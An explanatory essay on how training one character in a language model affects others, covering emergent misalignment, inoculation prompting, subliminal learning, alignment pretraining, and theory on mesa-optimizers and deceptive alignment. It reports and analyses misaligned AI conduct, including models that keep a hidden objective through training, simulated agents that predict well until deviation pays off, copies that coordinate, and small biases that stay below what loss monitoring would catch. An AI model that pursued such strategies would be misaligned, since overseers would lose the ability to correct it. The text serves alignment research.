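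If a router switches between personas, the activations and the style of the text should change suddenly, whereas leakage would shift every character slightly towards the Assistant. To test the case of Alice and Bob, a researcher could train a probe on ordinary lies and apply it while the model generates text denying knowledge of the Olympics. The probe should activate if the speaker is Alice lying, but not if it is Bob, who doesn't know about them.

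None of these experiments would show whether a tilt serves the Assistant's goals or is merely one of its traits appearing in other text. That would require a separate test.

### From the Assistant to other characters

The coin-flip figures come from one chat model and its base model, and the comparison of activity during the user's turn also comes from Anthropic. The informal trials on Qwen and Gemma suggest that the amount and type of post-training make a large difference, so a result for Claude may not hold for a model that another company trained differently.

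The Assistant is also unusual because it is the only one of the model's characters whose replies the developer has tried to improve. David has had no such training, and shared weights alone don't imply that his rivalry with Linda would affect a stranger's coin toss.

The base model provides some evidence about such characters. It received the same 50 prompts in the same chat format, so it had to predict a reply from some kind of assistant, a character known only from the prompt. Its predictions for the coin toss stayed near even. This evidence is weak because the base model may not have given its assistant any preferences among tasks. A better test would first describe to the base model an assistant with strong likes and dislikes, then have the user toss the coin.

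## How training on one character changes others

While the weights stay fixed, simulating David in one conversation cannot affect another conversation that contains nothing he wrote or caused. But if a developer trains the model on his scene, training changes weights that the model also uses for the honest manager and the Assistant, even though neither appears in the scene. How much their lines change depends on how much predicting them has in common with predicting the scene.

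### Why an update crosses from one prompt to another

Let log p(A) be the log-probability that a model gives to a training text about character A. The gradient g_A is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast log p(A) rises as that weight increases. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ + η g_A

Text about a second character, B, has its own gradient, g_B. If the step is small, the log-probability of B's text changes by approximately

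Δ log p(B) ≈ η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A weight that affects only one of the texts contributes nothing. A weight increases the sum if the same change to it would make both texts more likely, and decreases the sum if that change would make one more likely and the other less likely. Training on A therefore makes B's text more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative.

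A toy model with three parameters, s, a and b, shows the effect. Character A is rude with probability σ(s + a) and character B with probability σ(s + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both characters share s, while a affects only A and b affects only B. At the start, s = 0 and a = b = −3, so each character is rude 4.7% of the time.

Training the model on one example of A being rude raises both s and a. The gradient of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.953 here, so a step of size 1 raises each by 0.953. A's probability of being rude rises to 25.1% and B's to 11.4%, although the example didn't mention B. If the characters had no number in common, the same step would raise A's probability to 11.4% and leave B's at 4.7%.

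The two gradients overlap only at s, so their dot product is 0.953², or 0.907, and the formula predicts that B's probability will grow by a factor of about e^0.907, or 2.5. It actually grows by a factor of 2.4. If B's probability were σ(b − s), the same step would make B more polite, lowering its probability of being rude to 1.9%.

Nearly every weight in a real model is shared, but the gradients for unrelated texts may still be almost at right angles, as random directions in a very large space usually are. An update should carry over most between texts that the model predicts in similar ways. The formula is only a guide to actual training, which takes many steps and usually scales the update to each weight separately.

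### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious responses in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset. Theirs contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered by the Assistant with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting models as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

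The original study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but had users request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the standard tests. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause it, and the circumstances in which the Assistant wrote the code also mattered.

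Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts from outside the training data. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

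GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct answers. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores answers the model has written. Rewarding wrong answers in one field again caused misalignment in others, even though the grader supplied only scores and no text to copy. The original model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, while the retrained models' reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona.

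### The features that fine-tuning strengthens

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, then compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

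They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions by giving the model a persona. Adding the feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Across the fields tested, the increase in this feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

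Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the ones that make such answers more likely. A villain who gives bad advice about cars also behaves badly in other situations, so strengthening that persona makes the model behave badly there too. In the toy model, the feature would correspond to s, which the model uses both for villains in stories and for the Assistant.

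The toxic persona feature doesn't fully explain the fine-tuned models' bad behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. The method also favours features from pre-training because the autoencoder's training data came from that stage.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

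Marks and colleagues propose a way to predict how training will generalize. For a prompt x and a reply y, they ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In the language of probability,

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest assistant writes code with a security flaw 2% of the time, and a malicious one 60%. A single flawed reply then raises the probability of malice from 1% to 23%. If the user had asked for flawed code, and both kinds of assistant would supply it 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 1%. This would explain why the educational control had so little effect.

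The idea also covers changes unrelated to malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. Bird names have no obvious connection to the number of states, but someone in the nineteenth century might well have used those names and given that number.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the educational control into a general method. They put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training conversation, then removed it for testing. In a simple demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

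Tan and colleagues then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks to get a high score, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Each had a matching control dataset that did not cause it. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The result for the third dataset is surprising, because liking out-of-tune recorder solos is not malicious. They suggest that the model nonetheless detects slight ill will in such answers, and that the instruction accounts for it.

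The content of the instruction mattered. With the insecure code, an instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string.

Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the training examples less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. The toy model behaves this way. Suppose an instruction adds 6 to A's score, so that A is rude 95.3% of the time before training. The gradient is then 0.047 instead of 0.953, and one training step raises B's rudeness from 4.7% to only 5.0%, compared with 11.4% without the instruction. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about A's character, although a model that did would show the same pattern.

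In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after this training. What the model had learned about a named character therefore affected how later training generalized.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

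Also in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which is much harder to explain by what a text implies about its writer. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. After this training, the student named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than before.

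Transfer did not occur when the two models had started pre-training from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version of it. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and that the teacher acquired its preference by moving a distance ε in direction u, where u has length 1. Training on the numbers then moves the student by δ. The squared distance between the two models changes by

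‖δ‖² − 2ε (δ · u)

For a small enough step, the second term outweighs the first, so the student moves closer to the teacher whenever δ · u is positive, and it picks up some of what that direction encodes, including the preference. If the models had started from different weights, a weight in the same position could have a different function in each, and there would be no reason to expect copying the teacher's numbers to produce its preference.

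*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since found transfer between models with different starting weights. The study used two families of small base models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had released versions that differ in known ways. Pythia's supposedly different starting weights turned out to be the same, so Tang, Anand and Paulo retrained two models. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any student trained on numbers from an unbiased model did.

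| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
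| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce, so shared starting weights aren't necessary. Sharing them still made a large difference in Pythia, which fits the geometric argument, but gave no advantage in OLMo unless the two models were also identical in everything else.

Some of the signal may be in the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers, working with larger chat models, found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A preference for bears might make certain numbers slightly more common in any model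 that learned from similar text. If so, a student could pick up the preference without sharing the teacher's weights.

In a different method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to transfer a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When the researchers removed the names from the training signal, almost none of the preference transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

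*Inoculation Prompting* also reports early signs that an instruction describing the trait can weaken subliminal learning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) finds that when researchers use a steering vector to give the teacher its bias, part of that vector reappears in the student's activations, at the layers where they steered the teacher. The student therefore acquires something close to the teacher's internal representation, even though it trains only on numbers.

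### Descriptions of AI as training data

A character's words can also affect other characters by becoming training text for a later model. Text about AI matters in practice because a chat model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a passage of the Assistant's private reasoning, which stopped just before the Assistant named its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about AI takeover. The researchers think it very unlikely that post-training had rewarded that goal.

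Training a model on statements about a character can have the same effect as training it on examples of the character's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training included no German replies.

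Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only what it contained about AI. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices, acting badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

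Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, it might choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles and podcasts, but not a second set of questions based on textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
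|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence for harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean only that the model's choices had become closer to random, and the score did not rise on the textbook questions. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes the Assistant worse, though Tice and colleagues trained each model only once.

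The benefit persisted after post-training. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly.

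Of the training experiments described here, this is the clearest case of some characters changing another. The AI systems in the documents are separate characters from the Assistant, and the documents contain none of the Assistant's replies. Those characters influenced the Assistant only through text that the researchers chose to include. The experiment leaves open whether a character could cause such an effect on purpose.

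### Changes that stay in a matching context

Training on one kind of prompt can affect some other prompts more than others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions such as how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

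The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When it was told to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the same instruction raised the rate from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

The toy model can develop in the same way. Suppose each step trains A to be rude and B to be polite. B's rudeness first rises to about 18% after three steps, because s grows quickly, and then falls to 9% after ten, by which time A is rude 91% of the time. The model now distinguishes A from B, but a third character C, who starts out like B and appears in no training example, would be rude 27% of the time. Corrective training protects only the cases it covers, and those the model treats like them, from such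 a change.

This may explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found no misalignment until at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Even with 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature had become more active, although the model still passed the test. Their test prompts may have lacked the cues needed to bring out the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with only 5% insecure code when they asked for answers as Python strings.

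Repairs can look more complete than they are for the same reason. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% by fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the misalignment rate after training on 10,000 helpful conversations was still 0.41% with the coding format, about ten times the rate without it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments largely to differences in the length of the training replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

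Inoculation can confine a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual format. When the researchers asked the model its name and requested that format, it answered Hitler 31% of the time. In other runs, they inoculated the model by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, which cut the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when they gave the same instruction during testing, the rate was close to 100%. In some runs, the model also identified as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

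The educational control also produced more misalignment than it had seemed to. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions into an educational setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both settings.

### Changed weights or a changed character

The two readings of these results can both be true, since any inference a model makes about a character takes place in its weights, but they imply different effects. If training changes mechanisms that all characters use, the effects should appear wherever the model uses those mechanisms, whereas if it changes the model's idea of who the Assistant is, other characters should stay mostly the same.

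The results with bird names and documents about AI are better explained by a change of character, because a fact about the kind of speaker connects the training text to the new behaviour. Changed weights better explain subliminal learning, at least in Pythia. If the numbers were simply evidence that their writer loves cats, a student with different starting weights should learn from them about as well as one that shares the teacher's.

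In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on narrow datasets, scoring only the Assistant's replies, then examined activations during the user's turn, before the Assistant had replied. The activations on unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions to those on the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompt had produced more similar activations before fine-tuning, as one would expect from the dot-product account. But activations during the user's turn also help produce the Assistant's reply, so the shift could equally reflect a change in the model's prediction of which character is about to speak.

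A direct test would use stories that leave the Assistant out. A researcher could have a model continue plain stories about an honest manager and about David, both before and after fine-tuning it on insecure code, and compare the results. If the manager became spiteful, the fine-tuning would have changed parts of the model that the characters share. The manager's references would be as generous as before if only the Assistant had changed.

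In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) passed on a liking for wolves to a Qwen model by training it on lists of numbers, each preceded by an instruction telling the model that it was ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal under the same instruction, the model named the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers. When it was told that it was Qwen, the rate never exceeded 1%. With no instruction, the rate was at most 13.3%, compared with 8.9% before training.

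A simpler mechanism may explain why the preference appears to belong to one character and not to another running on the same weights. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. In models trained under the name Qwen, most of the effect remained when they switched those additions off everywhere except at the word "Qwen", and it largely disappeared when they switched them off at that word alone. The name thus works as a trigger, and the student may have learned little about who Qwen or ChatGPT is supposed to be. They also report that subliminal learning vanishes when they train all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia under those conditions, so the sharp separation between the two names may not hold for other models or training methods.

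## Whether a modelled agent could use shared weights for its own goals

Goal-directed influence requires more than a leaked trait. For David's ambition to shape the honest manager's reference, when nothing in the prompt came from David, four conditions must hold together:

1. The circuit that works out what David would do also runs on the unrelated prompt.
2. The circuit represents that prompt as an occasion to act, so it registers which answer would serve David's goal.
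3. Its result reaches the output and shifts the probabilities in the direction that serves the goal.
4. Training leaves this machinery in place while correcting the model's errors on other text.

### How far the evidence supports each condition

The model very probably uses some of the machinery that simulates David on other text too, as the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found suggests. But a circuit that works out what *someone* wants helps David only if the model applies it to his goal. The preference direction follows the current character, so in the manager's reference it should represent what the manager favours.

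Recognizing an occasion to act is harder. The model would have to represent David's goal, identify this applicant as relevant to that goal, and compute which wording would help, all in the few steps its layers allow before it produces any text. None of the experiments described so far found a character's interests represented on a prompt unrelated to that character.

The evidence on whether a modelled agent's preferences affect the output is mixed. Gemma made nearly all the same choices after researchers removed the preference direction, so a representation can be active without having much effect on the model's choices. But the coin-flip experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can change the words a model writes for a user.

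Most of the theoretical dispute is about the remaining condition, which is whether training would create such machinery and then fail to remove it.

### Predictors that learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the error. It may sometimes find a network that is itself an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

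The network's objective can then differ from the one used in training. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

They use a toy model to explain why training might produce a network that searches. Let P be the total optimization that training can do, measured in bits, and let N be the number of different tasks. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching on any task it meets, and divide the rest among the N tasks. The total for each task is then

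(P − f(x))/N + x

This is greatest where f′(x) = N. If building the search requires f(x) = x², the best amount of search is N/2, or 5 bits for 10 tasks and 50 bits for 100, provided that P is large enough to cover it. Building a general search into the network is therefore more useful when the tasks are more varied, and text from the internet is certainly varied. However, Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable assumptions.

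They also argue that because people often act as optimizers, a system that predicts people has to reason about optimization, and could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. If they are right, learning to write schemers like David gives a model some of the parts it would need to scheme.

Having the parts is far from enough for David to use them. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, and warn against picturing it as a subagent inside the network. Their argument therefore supports something like the shoggoth better than it supports a character who exploits the model that generates him.

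Training also has to be able to produce such a network. It changes the weights in small steps, most of which must improve performance, and a half-built search procedure may be useless. A forward pass also has limited computing time, which should favour ready-made rules over searching. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers, but added that this would be hard to check because no one had a precise definition of an optimizer.

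A learned optimizer might also keep its own objective through training by behaving as training requires. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with an agent that makes five trips across a grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the weights after each of the first two trips, but not after later ones. If the agent goes to B on the first trip, training changes its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it keeps its objective and reaches B on the remaining three.

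This strategy works only if the agent's objective extends across changes to the weights, if it can model what training selects for, and if it expects the threat of modification to end. David does not qualify, because his ambition concerns a post in a story, not a neural network's weights. An AI character that knows training can change it would be a better candidate. The argument is theoretical and shows only that such a strategy would be consistent, not that training produces it.

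### Agents that predict well until it pays to deviate

Paul Christiano's malign-prior argument goes further, because it places the agent inside one of the predictor's hypotheses. It applies to an idealized predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives every program of L bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the next bit after 0101, the predictor compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

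In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu argues that some short programs simulate whole universes, because simple laws can produce complicated results, and the prior does not depend on how long a program takes to run. Intelligent agents with preferences may evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that predictors elsewhere use the prior, simulate the world around such a predictor, and arrange for their universe to output correct predictions. Their program would then keep its weight as the predictor received more data. When the predictor faced an important decision, the agents could output a false prediction that served their own goals.

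Xu guesses that it takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify a universe that produces such agents. The observations leading up to an important decision might contain a million bytes. Any program that accounts for them all has to be long, so the agents would add comparatively little to its length.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later deviates must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that nobody has to write the deviation into the program, because the agents arrive at it by reasoning, just as a person can form a plan that is not written in their genes. Another objection is that agents with different aims would cancel each other out. But a single simple universe might have most of the weight, and the agents in only a few universes may care about any particular decision.

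*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more basic difficulty that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. Agents inside a program therefore can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear what it means for them to search for universes where someone is using it.

A former sceptic takes the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), because the ideal predictor doesn't model itself as running on a computer in the world it predicts. The post still concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the agents' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes.

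The point that matters most for language models is in the comments below the post. One commenter considers a computable version of the predictor, limited to programs of a certain length and running time. If the best of these programs is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's expected total excess error over all its predictions is at most about 1,000 bits. That seems to leave little room for malicious predictions. Another commenter objects that an inner predictor with a goal could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction.

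Giving the actual outcome a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the predictor's loss, so a bound of 1,000 bits allows 50 such errors. This supports the objection, because the bound limits only the total loss, and a single error could be enough if it came at the right moment.

Unlike this ideal predictor, a language model doesn't keep a list of all possible programs, and no forward pass is long enough to simulate the evolution of life. Only a much more modest part of the argument applies to language models. If a component predicts every training text as well as an honest component would, training creates no pressure to remove it, whatever it would do on other text.

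### The same choice in many conversations

A modelled agent might not need to reach other conversations if the same circuit is already running in each of them. Frozen weights keep separate conversations independent, but they also make the circuit respond to the same input in the same way in each one.

If ten people assess an applicant and each independently has a 30% chance of voting no, the chance of at least six no votes is about 5%. If the assessors are instead ten copies of a model, which all vote no if and only if the application has a feature found in 30% of applications, that chance rises to 30% and the vote is always unanimous. Hubinger and colleagues cite Christiano's similar concern that many AI systems might fail at the same time and leave people unable to recover.

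Random sampling weakens the effect. Two copies that each have a 90% chance of voting no will agree 82% of the time, while two copies that each have a 50% chance will agree only half the time.

So far this is only a common cause, as with two calculators that have the same faulty circuit. Coordination requires the agent to take its copies into account, though not to exchange messages with them. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point each time a copy shades a reference, and gains 100 points if at least six of the ten copies do it. If it assumes that the others will answer honestly, it expects to lose a point by shading its own reference. If it reasons that all ten will make the same choice, it expects to gain 90 points overall by shading.

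Philosophers disagree about whether the second way of reasoning is rational. It is irrational under causal decision theory, because one copy's choice does not cause the others'. In either case, a researcher could test whether a language model reasons this way by keeping the payoffs fixed and varying how many copies the prompt says are answering. A model following a faulty rule would give the same answers whatever the number, while a coordinating agent should shade its references only when there are enough copies for the plan to work.

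### Why prediction training leaves little room for other aims

The writer porby argues that ordinary training on prediction is unlikely to produce such agents, because it grades every output immediately. An agent that learns a long game from its final score must learn thousands of intermediate moves that have no value in themselves. A language model in pre-training makes no such moves, because nothing further depends on a prediction once the training program has scored it.

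The training text is also fixed, so if the model distorted its prediction at token 10 to make token 50 easier to predict, its error at token 10 would rise and token 50 would stay the same. Training does reward the model for computing things at token 10 that help at token 50, as Wu and colleagues showed, but the model can store these results in the cache without distorting any output.

Porby also argues that variety in the training text makes a model less likely to develop a preference that influences everything it writes. A model might learn both chess and antichess, a version in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess player's preferences carry over into an ordinary game of chess, the model predicts bad moves and training corrects it. Each additional character, game or computer program in the training text rules out more of the preferences that could have this wider influence.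 With enough variety, porby thinks, the chance of such a preference developing is effectively zero.

By this argument, a general bias in David's favour would make the model's predictions worse, because in many documents the ambitious colleague fails or his rival gets the job. Bereska and Gavves (2023) make a similar point about the hero of a story in *Taming Simulators*. Heroes have enemies, so a model that predicts stories well will generate enemies too, although this is bad for the hero.

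Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, also think prediction is a comparatively safe thing to train for. They expect it to be easier to get a model to adopt this objective than any other they know of, because it is so simple. They imagine a myopic predictor, which makes each prediction as good as possible and never makes one worse to improve later ones. But they don't assume training will produce one. Their list of what a language model might be includes a collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of people, and a deceptive agent seeking power.

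### What a deviation costs

The cost of a biased prediction is easy to calculate. Suppose that in a certain situation the next token is "Yes" half the time, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.4 because this would suit David. If p is the true probability and q is the model's, the expected extra loss is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

= 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.6)

≈ 0.112 − 0.091 ≈ 0.020 nats

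The model incurs this loss, on average, each time the situation arises. After 100 occurrences, "Yes" should have come up about 50 times, compared with the 40 the model predicted, a gap of two standard deviations. Each training step raises or lowers the score for "Yes" in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the prediction, so the score rises on average until the bias is gone.

A prediction of 0.49 shifts the probability from 0.5 by a tenth as much as a prediction of 0.4, but adds only about a hundredth as much loss, or 0.0002 nats. The smaller bias would take some 10,000 occurrences to detect equally clearly. Ten biases of one percentage point therefore add a tenth as much loss as one bias of ten points, which favours an agent that exerts slight influence in many places.

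The effect on average loss also depends on how often the situation arises. If f is the share of training tokens at which it does, the average loss rises by 0.020 × f nats per token. Suppose it arises once in a billion tokens during a training run of 10 trillion. The model then sees 10,000 occurrences, enough to correct a bias of ten points if it treats them as alike. But the average loss rises by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token, so a developer watching the overall loss would not notice the bias.

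The same circuit may also be useful elsewhere. If it reduces loss by 0.001 nats on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is about 50,000 times the average increase from the rare bias. Training would then push strongly to keep the circuit and only weakly to correct how it works in one situation. It might eventually do both, by making the circuit's effect depend on the context. The calculation supports porby's claim that training pushes against such biases, but the push may be too weak to remove a rare one.

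### Why a simulated agent plans badly

Even if David's goal survived training, he might be bad at pursuing it. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues use a card game to explain why in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024). A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and a player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart always loses.

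The best strategy is obviously to play three diamonds. But suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Of all their games, 1/8 begin with a diamond and win, while 1/4 begin with a heart and win. If someone asks the model what a winning player would do first, it gives a diamond a probability of

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

This prediction is correct for those players but a poor guide to action. An agent that follows the model's predictions, always assuming it will win, would play the remaining diamonds perfectly if it began with one. But it usually begins with a heart, because the random players who chose a diamond tended to spoil their chances later, so it wins two thirds of its games instead of all of them.

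Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The simulated agent acts as if someone less competent will make its later decisions, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. Gaining influence across many prompts would require such a plan. If the model predicts that the next answer will come from a typical writer, it will underestimate how reliably other instances of the same circuit would cooperate.

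A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the prediction is already right. Simulated agents also have trouble with hidden information. When a model learns from experts who know something that the text leaves out, it treats an action as evidence of that knowledge, even when the model chose the action itself. In one experiment, experts opened a padlock using a 15-digit binary code they knew. Ten digits were the same in every game and five changed. A small model trained on their games could only guess the five that changed, but it still predicted success after its own guesses. David might similarly invent a fact about Linda and then plan as if he had known it all along.

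Retraining the model on its own actions reduces both problems. In the card game, each round of retraining on the model's own winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues proved that this kind of repeated retraining converges on an optimal strategy in any game with a finite number of states, actions and moves, as long as the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

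The experiments used very small models. In the padlock experiment, retraining lowered the measure of the false belief from 1.39 to 0.18. In noughts and crosses, with a draw counted as half a point, a model told to win scored 0.71 when it moved first against a random opponent, and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory predicts that it disappears only in the limit.

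These results suggest that agents simulated by a base model will often be poor long-term planners. They are less reassuring about chat models, because post-training often includes further training on the model's own outputs.

### Where the loss gives no correction

Training can correct only the predictions that it scores. If a situation never occurs in the training text, a bias in the model's predictions there adds nothing to the training loss, however large the bias is. Hubinger et al. (2023) accept that if all we know about a model is that it learned to predict, it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs.

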